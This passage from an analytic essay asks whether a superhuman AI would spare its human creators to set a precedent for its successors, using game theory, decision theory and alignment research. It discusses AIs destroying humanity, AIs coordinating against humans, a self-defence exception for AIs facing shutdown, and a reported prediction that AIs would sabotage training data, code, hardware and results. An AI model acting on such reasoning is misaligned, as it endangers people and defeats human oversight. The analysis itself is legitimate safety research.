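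Binmore (2006) argues in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* that showing cooperation can be an equilibrium is the easy part. There are usually many cooperative equilibria, and it is harder to explain which one the players will choose.

Players may fail to reach a better equilibrium even if all of them would prefer it. Binmore illustrates this with the Stag Hunt, in which Adam and Eve each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose they are stuck at 2 each and Adam promises to cooperate. He wants Eve to believe him whatever he intends, because her cooperation would raise his payoff from 0 to 4 if he keeps his promise and from 2 to 3 if he breaks it. Eve therefore learns nothing from the promise.

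An AI that teaches its successor to spare creators is in Adam's position. It wants its successor to spare it whether or not it spared its own creators, so its lessons are not evidence that it did. Humans who recommend the rule have the same credibility problem.

A worse possibility for humans is that the AIs adopt the rule but start it with Alpha. Each AI would have to spare any *AI* that built it, unless that AI had broken the rule. Alpha could then destroy humanity without breaking the rule, and would be better off by 1. Beta would spare Alpha, Gamma would spare Beta, and every later AI would have the same incentives and protection as before.

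Cigno and colleagues reject a family rule if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. If only the AIs count, the rule that protects humans fails this test. If humans count too, both that rule and its alternative pass, because each is better for somebody.

In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle explore voting as another way to choose among equilibria that favour different generations. In a vote on where the rule should start, humans would want the rule to include them, Alpha would want it to leave them out, and later AIs would have no stake. Humans could win if they held the vote while they still controlled Alpha. But Alpha could later ignore the result unless its successors would enforce it.

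Binmore thinks people evolved a sense of fairness to solve this problem. It helps them settle on one equilibrium among many, just as custom leads the French to drive on the right and the Japanese on the left. He thinks fairness resembles a bargain people would strike behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they would occupy. An AI that did not know its place in the chain might well choose a rule that protected every generation, including the human one.

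But Alpha knows that it is not human, and Binmore does not think that a hypothetical bargain binds anyone. In his account, fairness helps people decide how to balance the power they have, but does not replace that power. The folk theorem is no more reassuring for the weak, because it guarantees each player only what the others cannot prevent it from getting. Humans facing an AI able to destroy them may therefore be guaranteed nothing.

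Alpha may not know which rule its successors will follow. With *c* at 1, *L* at 10 and *q* at 0.2, it should spare humanity only if it thinks its successors are more likely than not to adopt the version of the rule that includes humans. If sparing humanity took only a billionth of what Alpha stood to lose, a 1 in 200 million chance of their adopting that version would be enough. But the successors might punish any AI that wasted resources on its creators, and the game doesn't show which is more likely.

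### Humans as the first generation

The best argument for including humans is that they are creators, so a rule that protects creators needs a special exception to leave them out. They also cannot have broken the rule, because they were produced by evolution, a process that nobody can spare or destroy. The first mother in Binmore's game is in the same position, because she had no mother to feed. Her daughter has to treat her as deserving, or the rule never starts.

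But AIs might see the rule as one about AIs sparing AIs, which is just as simple and has no exception in it either.

They might also adopt a broader rule, such as sparing anyone weaker than oneself. This would restrain even an AI that humans had not built, but humans have repeatedly broken the rule themselves. They have driven many species to extinction, and they kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, including the pigs that Filan mentioned. An AI could therefore treat humans as rule-breakers and destroy them without fear of punishment.

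Humans could plead that they did not know the rule, but the game does not address whether to excuse ignorance, because every player knows the rule from the start. The game also treats humanity as one player, although some people have never eaten meat and no one alive today had any part in the dodo's extinction. An AI could judge people individually, but this would take more effort than judging them together, and a selfish AI would do it only if its successors were going to check.

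A separate problem is that developers retrain models, switch them off and replace them. A rule about sparing one's creators does not cover this, because it restricts only what an AI does to whoever built it. But AIs might well want a self-defence exception that allows an AI to destroy a creator that is trying to destroy it. Under this exception, the steel AI in Salib's example did nothing wrong when it destroyed the paper clip AI.

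Almost any sensible creator would want to be able to switch off what it had built, so an AI could nearly always plead self-defence. Without the exception, Alpha would have to tolerate people who might switch it off, and that danger is part of *c*. With *q* at 0.2, *L* at 10 and Δ at 1, Alpha would tolerate them only if *c* were below 2. If humans routinely stored old models instead of deleting them, Alpha would have less to fear from a shutdown and *c* would be lower, but later AIs could still start the rule with Alpha.

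## Copies and forks that reason alike

A rule about sparing creators fails when later AIs cannot find out what earlier ones did, but a successor that decides the same way as its creator doesn't need to find out. If an AI destroys its makers, that is evidence that its own successor, reasoning the same way, will later destroy it.

### Playing against a twin

Two exact copies of an agent are in separate rooms. Each can keep $1, or give it up so that the other copy receives $10. Whatever the other copy does, each is $1 better off keeping its dollar, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But the copies are identical and face the same choice, so either both keep the dollar and end up with $1 each, or both give it up and end up with $10 each.

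Causal decision theory recommends keeping the dollar. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) explains that this theory compares acts while holding fixed everything outside the agent's control. Here, that includes what happens in the other room. Evidential decision theory drops this restriction and recommends giving the dollar up, because if the agent does so, its copy almost certainly does too. Functional decision theory also recommends giving it up, because the copies share a procedure whose output will be the same in both rooms.

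The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of cooperation "superrationality". *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies it to any sufficiently similar opponent, including civilisations elsewhere in the universe that we will never meet. People are often not similar enough. When Hofstadter put a dilemma of this kind to 20 friends in 1983, only six cooperated.

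An AI might not reason this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an agent does not gain more resources just because it follows one of these theories, so competition between AIs need not favour those that do. Some current models do at least endorse the idea. In the experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory all 100 times.

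Even a causal reasoner could have a motive to cooperate if it expects to fork, because changing its own procedure beforehand causes the fork to inherit the change. Once the fork exists, the reasoner can no longer change the fork's procedure this way.

### How alike they have to be

If *c* is 1, *L* is 10 and *q* is 0.5, sparing is worthwhile when 0.5 × Δ × 10 exceeds 1, so Δ must exceed 0.2.

Suppose that the successor makes the same choice as the AI with probability *m*, whichever way the AI chooses. The successor then destroys the AI with probability *m* if the AI destroys its creators, and with probability 1 − *m* if the AI spares them. The difference, Δ, is 2*m* − 1, so sparing them is the better choice only if the successor matches the AI more than 60 per cent of the time. With a near-exact fork that matches it 95 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.9, and the AI gains an expected 4.5 from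 sparing its creators and loses 1. With a retrained successor that matches it 55 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.1. The AI then gains only 0.5 from sparing its creators, and does better by destroying them.

The required match falls as the stakes rise. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents Newcomb's problem as the classic case dividing evidential from causal decision theory. A predictor offers someone two boxes, and the person may take one or both. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Soares calculates in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that leaving the $1,000 behind is worthwhile if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. If sparing humans took a billionth of what the AI stood to lose, a match of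 just over 50.0000001 per cent would be enough.

However, a high rate of agreement does not prove that one choice depends on the other. Suppose that 95 per cent of AIs spare their creators, each choosing independently. Any two of them will agree 90.5 per cent of the time, yet Δ is zero, because an AI learns nothing about the others' choices from its own. The test is how the successor would choose if the AI's own reasoning had come out differently.

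This is easy to work out for an exact copy, but functional decision theory has no settled answer for a successor that is only similar. Under the theory, an agent has to suppose that its procedure gives an output it does not in fact give. Since that output is a mathematical fact, this means supposing that a mathematical truth is false. The critical essay *Functional Decision Theory* asks how anyone could tell which other mathematical facts would then change too. An AI would need to know this to reason about a retrained successor, because the successor runs a different procedure. Soares accepts that this part of the theory is missing.

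Evidential decision theory avoids the difficulty by using ordinary probabilities. But the first AI in this position would have no record of earlier creators and successors from which to estimate those probabilities.

The link probably weakens with each round of changes. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to Oesterheld's idea, argues that an agent has less of this kind of influence over another agent as the two differ in more important ways. Suppose each round of retraining has a 30 per cent chance of breaking the link completely. Δ is then 0.7 after one round, 0.24 after four and 0.17 after five. With the figures above, a successor five rounds away gives the AI too little reason to spare anyone.

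### Treating the weak as the strong should treat you

Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) makes a more ambitious claim that comes close to supplying the payoff Vinge could not find for Good's "Meta-Golden Rule". Drescher argues that you should do what you would want everyone in a similar situation to do, because if you judge an act to be best, so would they. An agent that judges it best to kill the weak should therefore expect stronger agents to judge it best to kill that agent, to the extent that their situation is similar. Drescher excludes beings that do not make choices, because the symmetry fails for them. Humans do make choices, but a far more capable AI might think that what humans do counts as choosing no more than what a fish does.

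Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* uses a similar idea. An AI wakes near the centre of the galaxy more than two billion years ago and calculates that an older and stronger AI almost certainly already exists. To prepare its surrender, it simulates the older AI. The simulated AI explains that it too woke expecting to be the weaker one. If both promise that whichever is stronger will protect the other, each exchanges an even chance of annihilation for near-certain survival.

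In one form of the deal, the stronger AI leaves the weaker one a star system, where the weaker AI can serve its own values and those of its creators. A reader pointed out that this would not appeal to every AI. An AI that values every paper clip equally would rather have a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe than a guarantee of half. It would also gain little from a promise of one star system, because it would have to give one up whenever it turned out to be the stronger AI, and *c* would equal *L*.

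An AI with diminishing returns, however, would place almost no value on one star system if it owned a galaxy, but could value it a great deal if it would otherwise have nothing. Such an AI can gain even from a rule under which its successor treats it no better than it treated humans. That limit was a difficulty for the game between generations.

The older AI then asks the younger one to also spare every civilisation that might one day build an AI, because otherwise the older AI might never have existed. The younger AI replies that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". The older one says that, if it exists, it will destroy any AI that has not promised to spare such civilisations.

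This promise protects the makers of AIs that do not exist yet. An AI's own makers have already built it, so the promise covers them only if they could build another AI. Soares gave that possibility as a reason for an AI to kill its makers.

Alexander returned to the subject in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), written partly as an April Fool's joke. He imagines AIs in different universes agreeing to serve a mixture of all their values. Strong AIs might give weak ones more than the weak could demand, so that they would do better themselves in the cases where they had been weak. An AI might also refuse to join unless the others had already treated its creators kindly, which would protect civilisations that had not yet built their AI.

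### Paying after the rescue

A reader of Alexander's story objected that an AI thinking about this bargain already exists, so nothing it does can undo its creation. The AI could make peace with any AIs it met and still wipe out every civilisation that had not built one yet. The other half of the bargain has a similar weakness, because an AI that knows it is the stronger party has already received whatever the bargain could give it.

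Alexander's older AI answers by citing a thought experiment called Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in a desert when a driver stops. The driver is selfish, reads faces very well, and will take you to the city only if you are going to pay on arrival. Once you reach the city, paying gains you nothing, so if you are the sort of person who decides afresh at that point, you will not pay. The driver can see this in your face and leaves you to die, but would rescue someone who will pay anyway.

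Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* uses a hitchhiker's rescue from the desert to distinguish this way of reasoning from the Golden Rule. The hitchhiker pays because paying is the policy that leads to rescue, not out of kindness or gratitude.

Alexander's essay has a harsher example, known as counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $5. If it lands tails, he gives you $1 million, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,997.50 on average, but once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $5. Alexander compares someone who has seen heads to a rich person whom a poor person asks for help. He admits that he is ignoring whether the poor person can predict the rich one, and whether either made a decision before learning who was rich.

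The same change happens when an AI learns whether it is the stronger or the weaker of two parties. Suppose it starts with an even chance of being either, *c* is 1, *L* is 10 and Δ is 0.5. In expectation, it loses 0.5 and gains 2.5 from a policy of sparing the weaker party. If it then learns that it is the stronger and that nothing will ever threaten it, it loses 1 by sparing the other and gains nothing. Evidential decision theory, applied again with this knowledge, favours destroying the weaker party, while functional decision theory favours keeping the policy.

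Many philosophers think that evidential decision theory is right on this point, or at least that functional decision theory is wrong. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory, considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The referee thinks it is rational to take both boxes when you can see that both contain money, even though people disposed to do that will seldom find $1 million in the boxes.

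It is also unclear how much ignorance the policy requires. One commenter replying to Soares hopes that an AI might reason from a point at which it did not know which agent it was, but grants that this "could be crazy". The commenter also quotes a passage about how far back such reasoning should go, and whether it should start from ignorance of even one's own values or basic arithmetic.

An AI that humans build will probably never be that ignorant. By the time it can commit itself to anything, it will know that humans made it and are weaker than it is. It may not yet know whether a stronger AI will follow. As long as it is unsure, *q* is above zero, and a strong enough link with its successors gives it a reason to spare humans without any special policy. The policy would matter if the AI later learned that it had no stronger successor to fear. An AI that had sincerely adopted the policy would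 then keep sparing humans, while one that decided afresh would stop.

### Soares's rock

In the hitchhiker puzzle, the driver can read the traveller's face. In Turchin's version, humans are the driver, but they may not be able to read an AI. Soares bases his objection on this difference.

He agrees that two AIs reasoning in this way would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, but says each would do it only to get more paper clips. Against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the same AI would defect, because the rock does the same thing whatever the AI does. He thinks humanity is in the rock's position, because people will release an AI without being able to tell whether it would reciprocate, so it loses nothing by not reciprocating.

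Soares imagines someone who has trapped an AI in a box, guesses there is an even chance it would hand over half the universe, and releases it because a quarter of the universe on average sounds good. This person would also have released any treacherous AI that looked the same, and a treacherous one would get twice as many paper clips by keeping the whole universe. To strike a real bargain, the person would have to see how the AI would decide long after its release, including in any part of its mind it had made too obscure for humans to follow. Soares suspects that anyone who could do this could build a friendly AI instead.

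Another commenter described how AIs might bargain with each other and leave people out. Suppose the AI in the box wants paper clips and its owners demand half the universe. If it refuses, they will build another AI, which wants staples. The first AI can offer to refuse, giving the second its chance, if the second agrees to make three-quarters paper clips and one-quarter staples. Both AIs do better than if the first had accepted the owners' terms, and the humans get nothing. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he thought such agents "coordinate well with each other (and not so with us)".

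One reply is that all this holds for large shares of the universe, but an AI might still spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on humans. Soares doubts that an AI would leave humans even a single star system. He thinks it could come to put the odds that humans had checked the right thing at roughly 1 in 40 billion trillion, the chance of correctly guessing about 75 coin tosses in a row.

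Assadi was more hopeful when he discussed the matter with Filan. He rejected bargaining with agents one knows nothing about, since anyone can invent an agent with any preferences. But he accepted that two agents could coordinate without contact if they could simulate each other, and he thought humans could take part because an AI could emulate human brains or train a model on human data. This would help an AI predict humans but would not help humans predict the AI, which Soares says they cannot do.

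Soares's objection is strong against a bargain between humans and an AI, but weaker against the argument from successors, which doesn't require humans to predict anything. Soares describes a world in which an AI should cooperate with the rock. One in ten of the players it expects to meet is a rock, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. The argument from successors amounts to the claim that an AI's successors resemble those other players. Soares doubts that many wealthy agents anywhere resemble them, but he is thinking mainly of aliens. An AI's own forks might match its behaviour towards the rock without caring about the rock, as long as their choice about the AI really is the same as the AI's choice about the rock.

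### Which choice the successor repeats

Arbital illustrates shared reasoning by imagining a pocket calculator on Mars that thinks it could answer 5 while all other calculators still answer 4. It can't if they are all adding 2 and 2. A calculator adding 2 and 3 does answer 5, but that doesn't show what the others will answer for 2 and 2. Likewise, two AIs with identical procedures can choose differently if they face different questions.

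This is a problem even for a perfect fork. Suppose that an AI forks before deciding what to do about humans. Humans made both copies, so the fork faces the same choice about them. If the AI destroys humans, it learns that the fork would have destroyed them too, but it does not learn that the fork will destroy the AI, because attacking an equal has different risks and rewards from attacking humans.

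The argument therefore needs a description that covers both acts. "Destroy my creators" fits well if the AI builds its successor itself, since the AI is then the successor's creator. A narrower description, "destroy weak creators", may leave the AI out. If each AI is only slightly less capable than its successor, it can hide, fight back or do useful work, while humans may be unable to do any of these. Small steps between generations would then make the AI safer and remove its reason to spare humans.

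The description might also be broader, such as "destroy whatever is in my way", which doesn't depend on who created whom. An AI that uses half the energy in a galaxy is far more in the way than people on one planet, so its successor might destroy the AI even if it would have left the people alone. A successor with exactly the same goals might not find the AI in its way at all. Either way, the AI learns little about its own fate from what it does to humans.

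Onlookers decided how broadly to read a robbery in the dispute over property, but here what counts is how each AI frames its own decision. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares observes that people can let everything about themselves into a decision, even the wind on their face, or can reduce it to a simple, abstract problem. If you simplify Newcomb's problem in this way, a predictor who has no idea what you will draw may still easily foresee how many boxes you will take. Similarly, an AI that asked only whether to spare its creators would face the same decision as many of its successors. But a capable AI would normally want to consider the details, including how dangerous these particular creators are, and each detail makes it less likely that its successor faces the same decision.

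The reasoning is also circular. If both AIs treat the two cases as the same, Δ is high, so sparing one's creators is the better choice and each AI is right to treat the cases as the same. If both treat them as different, Δ is zero, and destroying one's creators is the better choice for each. Similarity between the AIs does not determine which of these will happen.

The AIs might settle on sparing only creators that reason as they do. Each AI would then have the protection it wanted from its successor, and none would have to give anything up to spare humans. In the game between generations, the AIs could also follow a rule that started with the first AI, but they had to adopt it together and enforce it. Agents that reason alike could each arrive at this narrower rule independently, for the same reason that they cooperate with one another and not with a rock.

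### Copies with nothing to fight about

Even if the successor faces the same choice, strong similarity can defeat the argument. When two AIs are more alike, one's choice reveals more about the other's, but they usually have less to fight over. An AI that only wants the universe to contain paper clips loses almost nothing if an exact copy destroys it, because the copy will make the paper clips.

If each AI instead values its own survival or, like Salib's metal-bending AI, has a goal that refers to the AI itself, *L* stays at 10 no matter how similar the two AIs are.

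To compare the two cases, let Δ be the degree of similarity, from 0 to 1. For AIs that do not care who achieves the goal, let *L* be 10 × (1 − Δ), so that it shrinks as similarity grows. With *q* at 0.5, sparing is worthwhile when the saving exceeds 1.

| Similarity (Δ) | Expected saving if the AIs care only about the goal | Expected saving if each values its own survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 4.75 |
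| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

For AIs that care only about the goal, sparing humans is worthwhile when similarity is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the successor's choice is too weakly connected to the AI's, and above it, the AI has little reason to avoid being replaced. For AIs that value their own survival, sparing humans is worthwhile at any similarity above 0.2. If sparing humans meant giving up only a billionth of what an AI could lose, the range for AIs that care only about the goal would extend almost from 0, where the successor's reasoning is unrelated, to 1, where the successor is a perfect copy.

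Systems that reason alike can have different goals. A developer might train a model to make paper clips and then retrain it to make steel, changing its goal but very little about how it makes decisions. The argument is strongest in this case, because the two systems would have conflicting goals but might still make the same choices. However, the developer would have made the steel-making system, and the paper clip AI would have no reason to build it.

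## An AI that can write its successor's goals

An AI whose goal is to make paper clips will try to build a successor with the same goal. So whether the argument from successors works for an AI that can choose its successor's goals depends on how often the successor turns out as intended.

Let *s* be the chance that an agent later faces a successor able to destroy it, and *k* the chance that the agent gives this successor the goals it intends. Goal control is complete when *k* is 1. The chance that the agent faces such a successor whose goals it has not fixed is therefore *q* = *s* × (1 − *k*). With *s* at 0.5, Δ at 0.5 and *L* at 10, the sparing condition gives these results.

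| *k* | *q* | Expected saving from sparing (*q* × Δ × *L*) | Does sparing pay if *c* is 1? | Does sparing pay if *c* is 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

The argument therefore fails for an agent with complete control over its successors' goals, however little it would give up by sparing its creators. With less control, the result depends on how much it would give up, *c*. If *c* is 1, sparing stops being worthwhile once *k* reaches 0.6. If *c* is 0.001, sparing is worthwhile until *k* reaches 0.9996, when only 1 in 2,500 powerful successors turns out to have the wrong goals. If the AI gave up a billionth of what it could lose, the figure would be 1 in 250 million.

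These figures are for successors that the AI builds itself. If humans or a rival AI build one, this AI has no say in its goals, so *k* is 0. Even an AI with complete control over its own creations could still be in danger from a successor it didn't build. But if humans build that successor, the danger also adds to *c*, because killing the humans would remove the danger.

### Obedient successors and deaf ones

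A critic could deny the table's assumption that sparing humans affects every stray successor equally. If the AI succeeds, its successor has the intended goals and doesn't need an example. If the AI fails badly, its successor may want something so different that no example would restrain it. Sparing humans would not help the AI in either case.

The first half of this dilemma is sound. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs would generally try to protect their goals from change, because a future self with different goals would stop pursuing the current ones. An AI that cares only about its goals would lose very little by handing everything to a faithful successor, as with an exact copy. An AI that also wants to survive could include its own survival among the goals it passes on, and an obedient successor would keep it running. Neither AI would need to spare its creators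 to set an example for its successor.

The second half is weaker, because a successor can have the wrong goals and still care about how others will treat it. Assadi thinks we probably couldn't negotiate with an AI that had the goals of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. But a paper clip maximiser could work, invest and spend its earnings on paper clips. It would rather own the whole world, but a revolt might fail, so it would compare how many paper clips it could expect from revolting and from working.

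An AI that had been trying to build a staple maximiser would regard this successor as a failure, but one it could still influence. Precedent could matter for successors like this because, although they have other goals, they still respond to expectations and reputation.

However, a selfish successor responds to precedent only if it expects to face uncontrolled successors of its own. A more capable AI will probably control its successors' goals better than its creator did, and one with complete control would have no reason to follow the precedent. If four out of five stray successors have complete control, Δ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With *k* at 0.9, the expected saving falls from 0.25 to 0.05, which is still 50 times *c* if *c* is 0.001. With *k* at 0, the expected saving falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and sparing is no longer worthwhile if *c* is 1.

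Successors that respond to precedent may also be rare. Suppose that precedent halves the danger from those that respond and has no effect on the rest. With *k* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.001, sparing is worthwhile only if more than 1 in 250 stray successors respond. Nobody knows the real share, which probably depends on what went wrong. A successor that training gave the wrong goals may well respond if it can still plan and weigh risks, but it may not if training damaged its ability to plan.

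The AI could also try to give its successor just one rule, against destroying one's creator, which looks easier than passing on all its goals. If that worked, it would not need to set a precedent by sparing its own creators. But the rule might fail, since the AI's makers probably tried to give it a similar one and it is still considering whether to kill them.

### Bending metal and casting it

Salib's main reason for thinking that AIs will struggle to control their successors is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward in training. In his example, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening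 the last chest, although half of them were useless.

An AI seems to have an advantage over human developers, because it may be able to read its own objective function, the formula that scored it in training, and train a successor on the same formula. Salib argues that this would not help, because the AI may not care about the formula. Suppose that training rewarded it for making paper clips, but it learned to value bending metal into their shape. It trains a successor on the same formula, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor scores higher on the formula, but the first AI considers the cast metal wasted. Each then has a reason to destroy the other first.

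To pass on its actual goal, the AI would have to find that goal in its own neural network, where it may be spread across billions of parameters. Human researchers face the same problem. An exact copy would keep the goal but be no more capable than the original. Salib thinks even running the same AI on much faster hardware might change its goals. He compares it to a simulated human brain running at high speed, which would struggle to deal with the slow world around it and would come to solve problems differently.

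This argument applies mainly to AIs that come out of training as current ones do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs will eventually change themselves freely, as they write in their online supplement page *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* An AI might learn to understand and edit its own parameters, or it might design a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. Its *k* could then be far higher than human developers have achieved.

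### Trusting a mind you cannot predict

Even if an AI could read its own goals, it would have to judge what a more capable mind would do with them. It cannot predict the successor's acts in detail, because if it could, it would already be as capable as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this limit the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. They call reasoning reliably, in general terms, about a smarter successor "Vingean reflection."

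One way to reason about a successor in general terms is to prove something about every act it might take. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Suppose Alpha is an AI that does only what it can prove to be safe, and it wants to build Beta, a more capable AI that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms.

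1. Alpha cannot check Beta's acts in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any act Beta proves safe really is safe.
2. Beta reasons from Alpha's own axioms, so Alpha would in effect be proving that its own proofs of safety are always right.
3. By Löb's theorem, if Alpha can prove "if I can prove that this act is safe, then it is safe", it can also prove that the act is safe.
4. This holds for every act, so Alpha could prove that any act is safe, including a disastrous one.

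If Alpha's reasoning is consistent, Alpha therefore cannot give Beta a general guarantee. It might be able to give one to a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could do the same only for one with even weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed two ways around this problem. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each method produces an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start.

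But *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, notes that under one of the two proposals, every agent puts off the work because it trusts the next agent to achieve the goal. The other proposal avoids this, but its agents trust exact copies of themselves with only some of their goals. According to the list, most logical agents with a strict safety rule would want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future.

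It is unclear how much of this matters outside logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way, and offers two that do not. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the theorem shows only that an agent cannot certify its own reasoning in advance. Humans cannot do that either, yet they still reason. The argument seems right about ordinary trust. Fallenstein and Soares themselves think it unlikely that real AIs would act entirely on formal proofs.

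An AI might settle for a high probability of safety instead. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic positive results. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it, along with whatever other properties the argument needs, is not motivated to change it. They study updateless decision theory, which recommends the act the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and find conditions under which an agent that follows it never prefers to modify itself.

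The most developed result from Demski and colleagues holds only under strict conditions. Each modification can change how the agent responds to only one observation, and it cannot force further modifications. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows some error in this estimate and finds that the error carries over to the final guarantee without growing. The guarantee becomes exact only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

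These results would not bring *k* to 1 even if they held without restrictions. They are about whether an agent *wants* to change itself, and an agent that doesn't want to could still damage its goals by accident or train a successor that doesn't turn out as intended. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never gets to see all the consequences.

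An AI could have excellent control over its successors' goals without a proof, but it would struggle to know how reliable that control was. When sparing humans takes a billionth of what the AI could lose, the precedent is worth setting unless failures are rarer than 1 in 250 million. To be 95 per cent confident from tests alone that failures are that rare, the AI would have to test about 750 million successors without a failure. Even then, a successor with other goals might behave well until the tests were over.

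### Drift

An AI that gives its successor the right goals still has to preserve them through every later copy and upgrade. Assadi told Filan that "cultural evolution" will affect which kinds of AI people build and copy, so later AIs will drift away from the originals. He pointed out that neither a brain nor an AI keeps its values in a separate file, so those values can change when anything else in the system changes.

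If each generation has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing on its goals intact, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 generations is about 37 per cent. Caplan's ems went through about 100 generations in a human year, and at that speed 1,000 generations would take ten years.

Competition can make drift faster. Suppose one AI in a million has a slightly different goal that leads it to make more copies of itself, so its kind grows 10 per cent faster per generation than the others. After about 145 generations, half of all AIs will have the new goal.

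However, an AI can correct errors far better than living things can. It can compare every copy with a stored original and delete any that differ. If the original might be corrupt too, it can keep three copies and go by the majority. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that any one copy is corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 1 in 100 million. A few more copies would make the chance of an accidental change negligible, as long as the copies did not share a flaw.

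This protects an AI that stays the same, but an upgrade is supposed to differ from the original. To correct an upgrade, the AI would have to know which differences affect the goals, so it would again have to find its goals in its own network. A reader of Salib's argument suggested that an AI could improve itself in small steps and restore a backup if its values changed. Salib replied that an AI with new goals would want to keep them and refuse to go back. Someone else would have to restore the backup, and would need enough power to overrule the improved AI.

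Another reader proposed making only temporary copies, deleting each after a short time or when its task was done, and never copying a copy. This would keep drift small and might be enough for a research project in one data centre. It would be much less useful for agents that must work for centuries around distant stars.

### An AI that is its makers' mistake

An AI willing to kill its makers is presumably not what they meant to build. It has at least one example of makers who failed, and it might conclude that it could also fail when it builds a successor.

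The strength of this evidence depends on how many other AIs turned out well. If humans have built only one powerful AI and it turned out wrong, the task is probably hard. If they have built 1,000, even a success rate of 99.9 per cent would produce one failure on average. Any AI that asks itself this question will be one of the failures, however rare they are.

The AI could also reply that its task is easier than its makers' was, because it is more capable than they were and only has to pass on goals that a machine already has, whereas humans were trying to specify values they cannot fully state. One reader told Salib that a paper clip maximiser might find it especially easy to check a successor because its goal is simple. Another doubted that simplicity would help much. If Salib is right about misgeneralisation, the real goals of a trained AI may not be simple.

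An AI more capable than its makers may still fail to give its successor the goals it intends, because the successor will be more capable than it is. The gap in capability between the two may matter more than how capable either one is. An AI without rivals could keep the gap small by improving in many small steps, but its goals could then drift over more generations.

Salib has a better reason to think that the AI's task is hard. He argues that aligning an improved AI is harder than improving one. If it were easier, humans would probably have learned to do it by now, since they already know how to improve AI. So if AIs could easily control their successors, humans could probably have controlled the first AIs. An AI that doesn't do what its makers intended therefore probably can't easily control its own successors.

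This gives the AI some reason to expect its *k* to be below 1 at first, but not to expect it to stay there. A more capable mind with more time may solve a problem that humans failed to solve. One of Salib's readers made the related point that an AI that solves alignment for its own purposes has done nothing to make itself safe for humans.

### Other ways to be safe from a successor

Sparing its creators is an indirect way for an AI to guard against a successor. The AI could instead build no successor, verify the ones it builds, or keep them too weak to threaten it.

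Salib expects AIs to choose the first. He predicts that AI progress will plateau for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way", because AIs will understand the danger of a more capable successor before they know how to align one. They might also try to stop humans from building one by corrupting training data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or faking results to mislead researchers. This would lower *s* without killing anyone. AIs would have an extra motive, since developers tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive.

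Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib's readers suggested ways to do this without much risk, such as learning more about the world, building better processors or training narrow AIs to use as tools. Salib granted that some improvements are safer than others but thought the safer ones would probably bring smaller gains. Another reader argued that an AI facing deletion should gamble on a successor whose goals are only roughly like its own, because it would otherwise lose everything.

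The AI may not have the choice, either. Developers already use AI models to help build the next ones. If some AIs can choose, the first to improve themselves may be those that care least about keeping their goals. Such an AI would lose little if its successor had different goals, so its *L* may be too small to make a precedent worthwhile.

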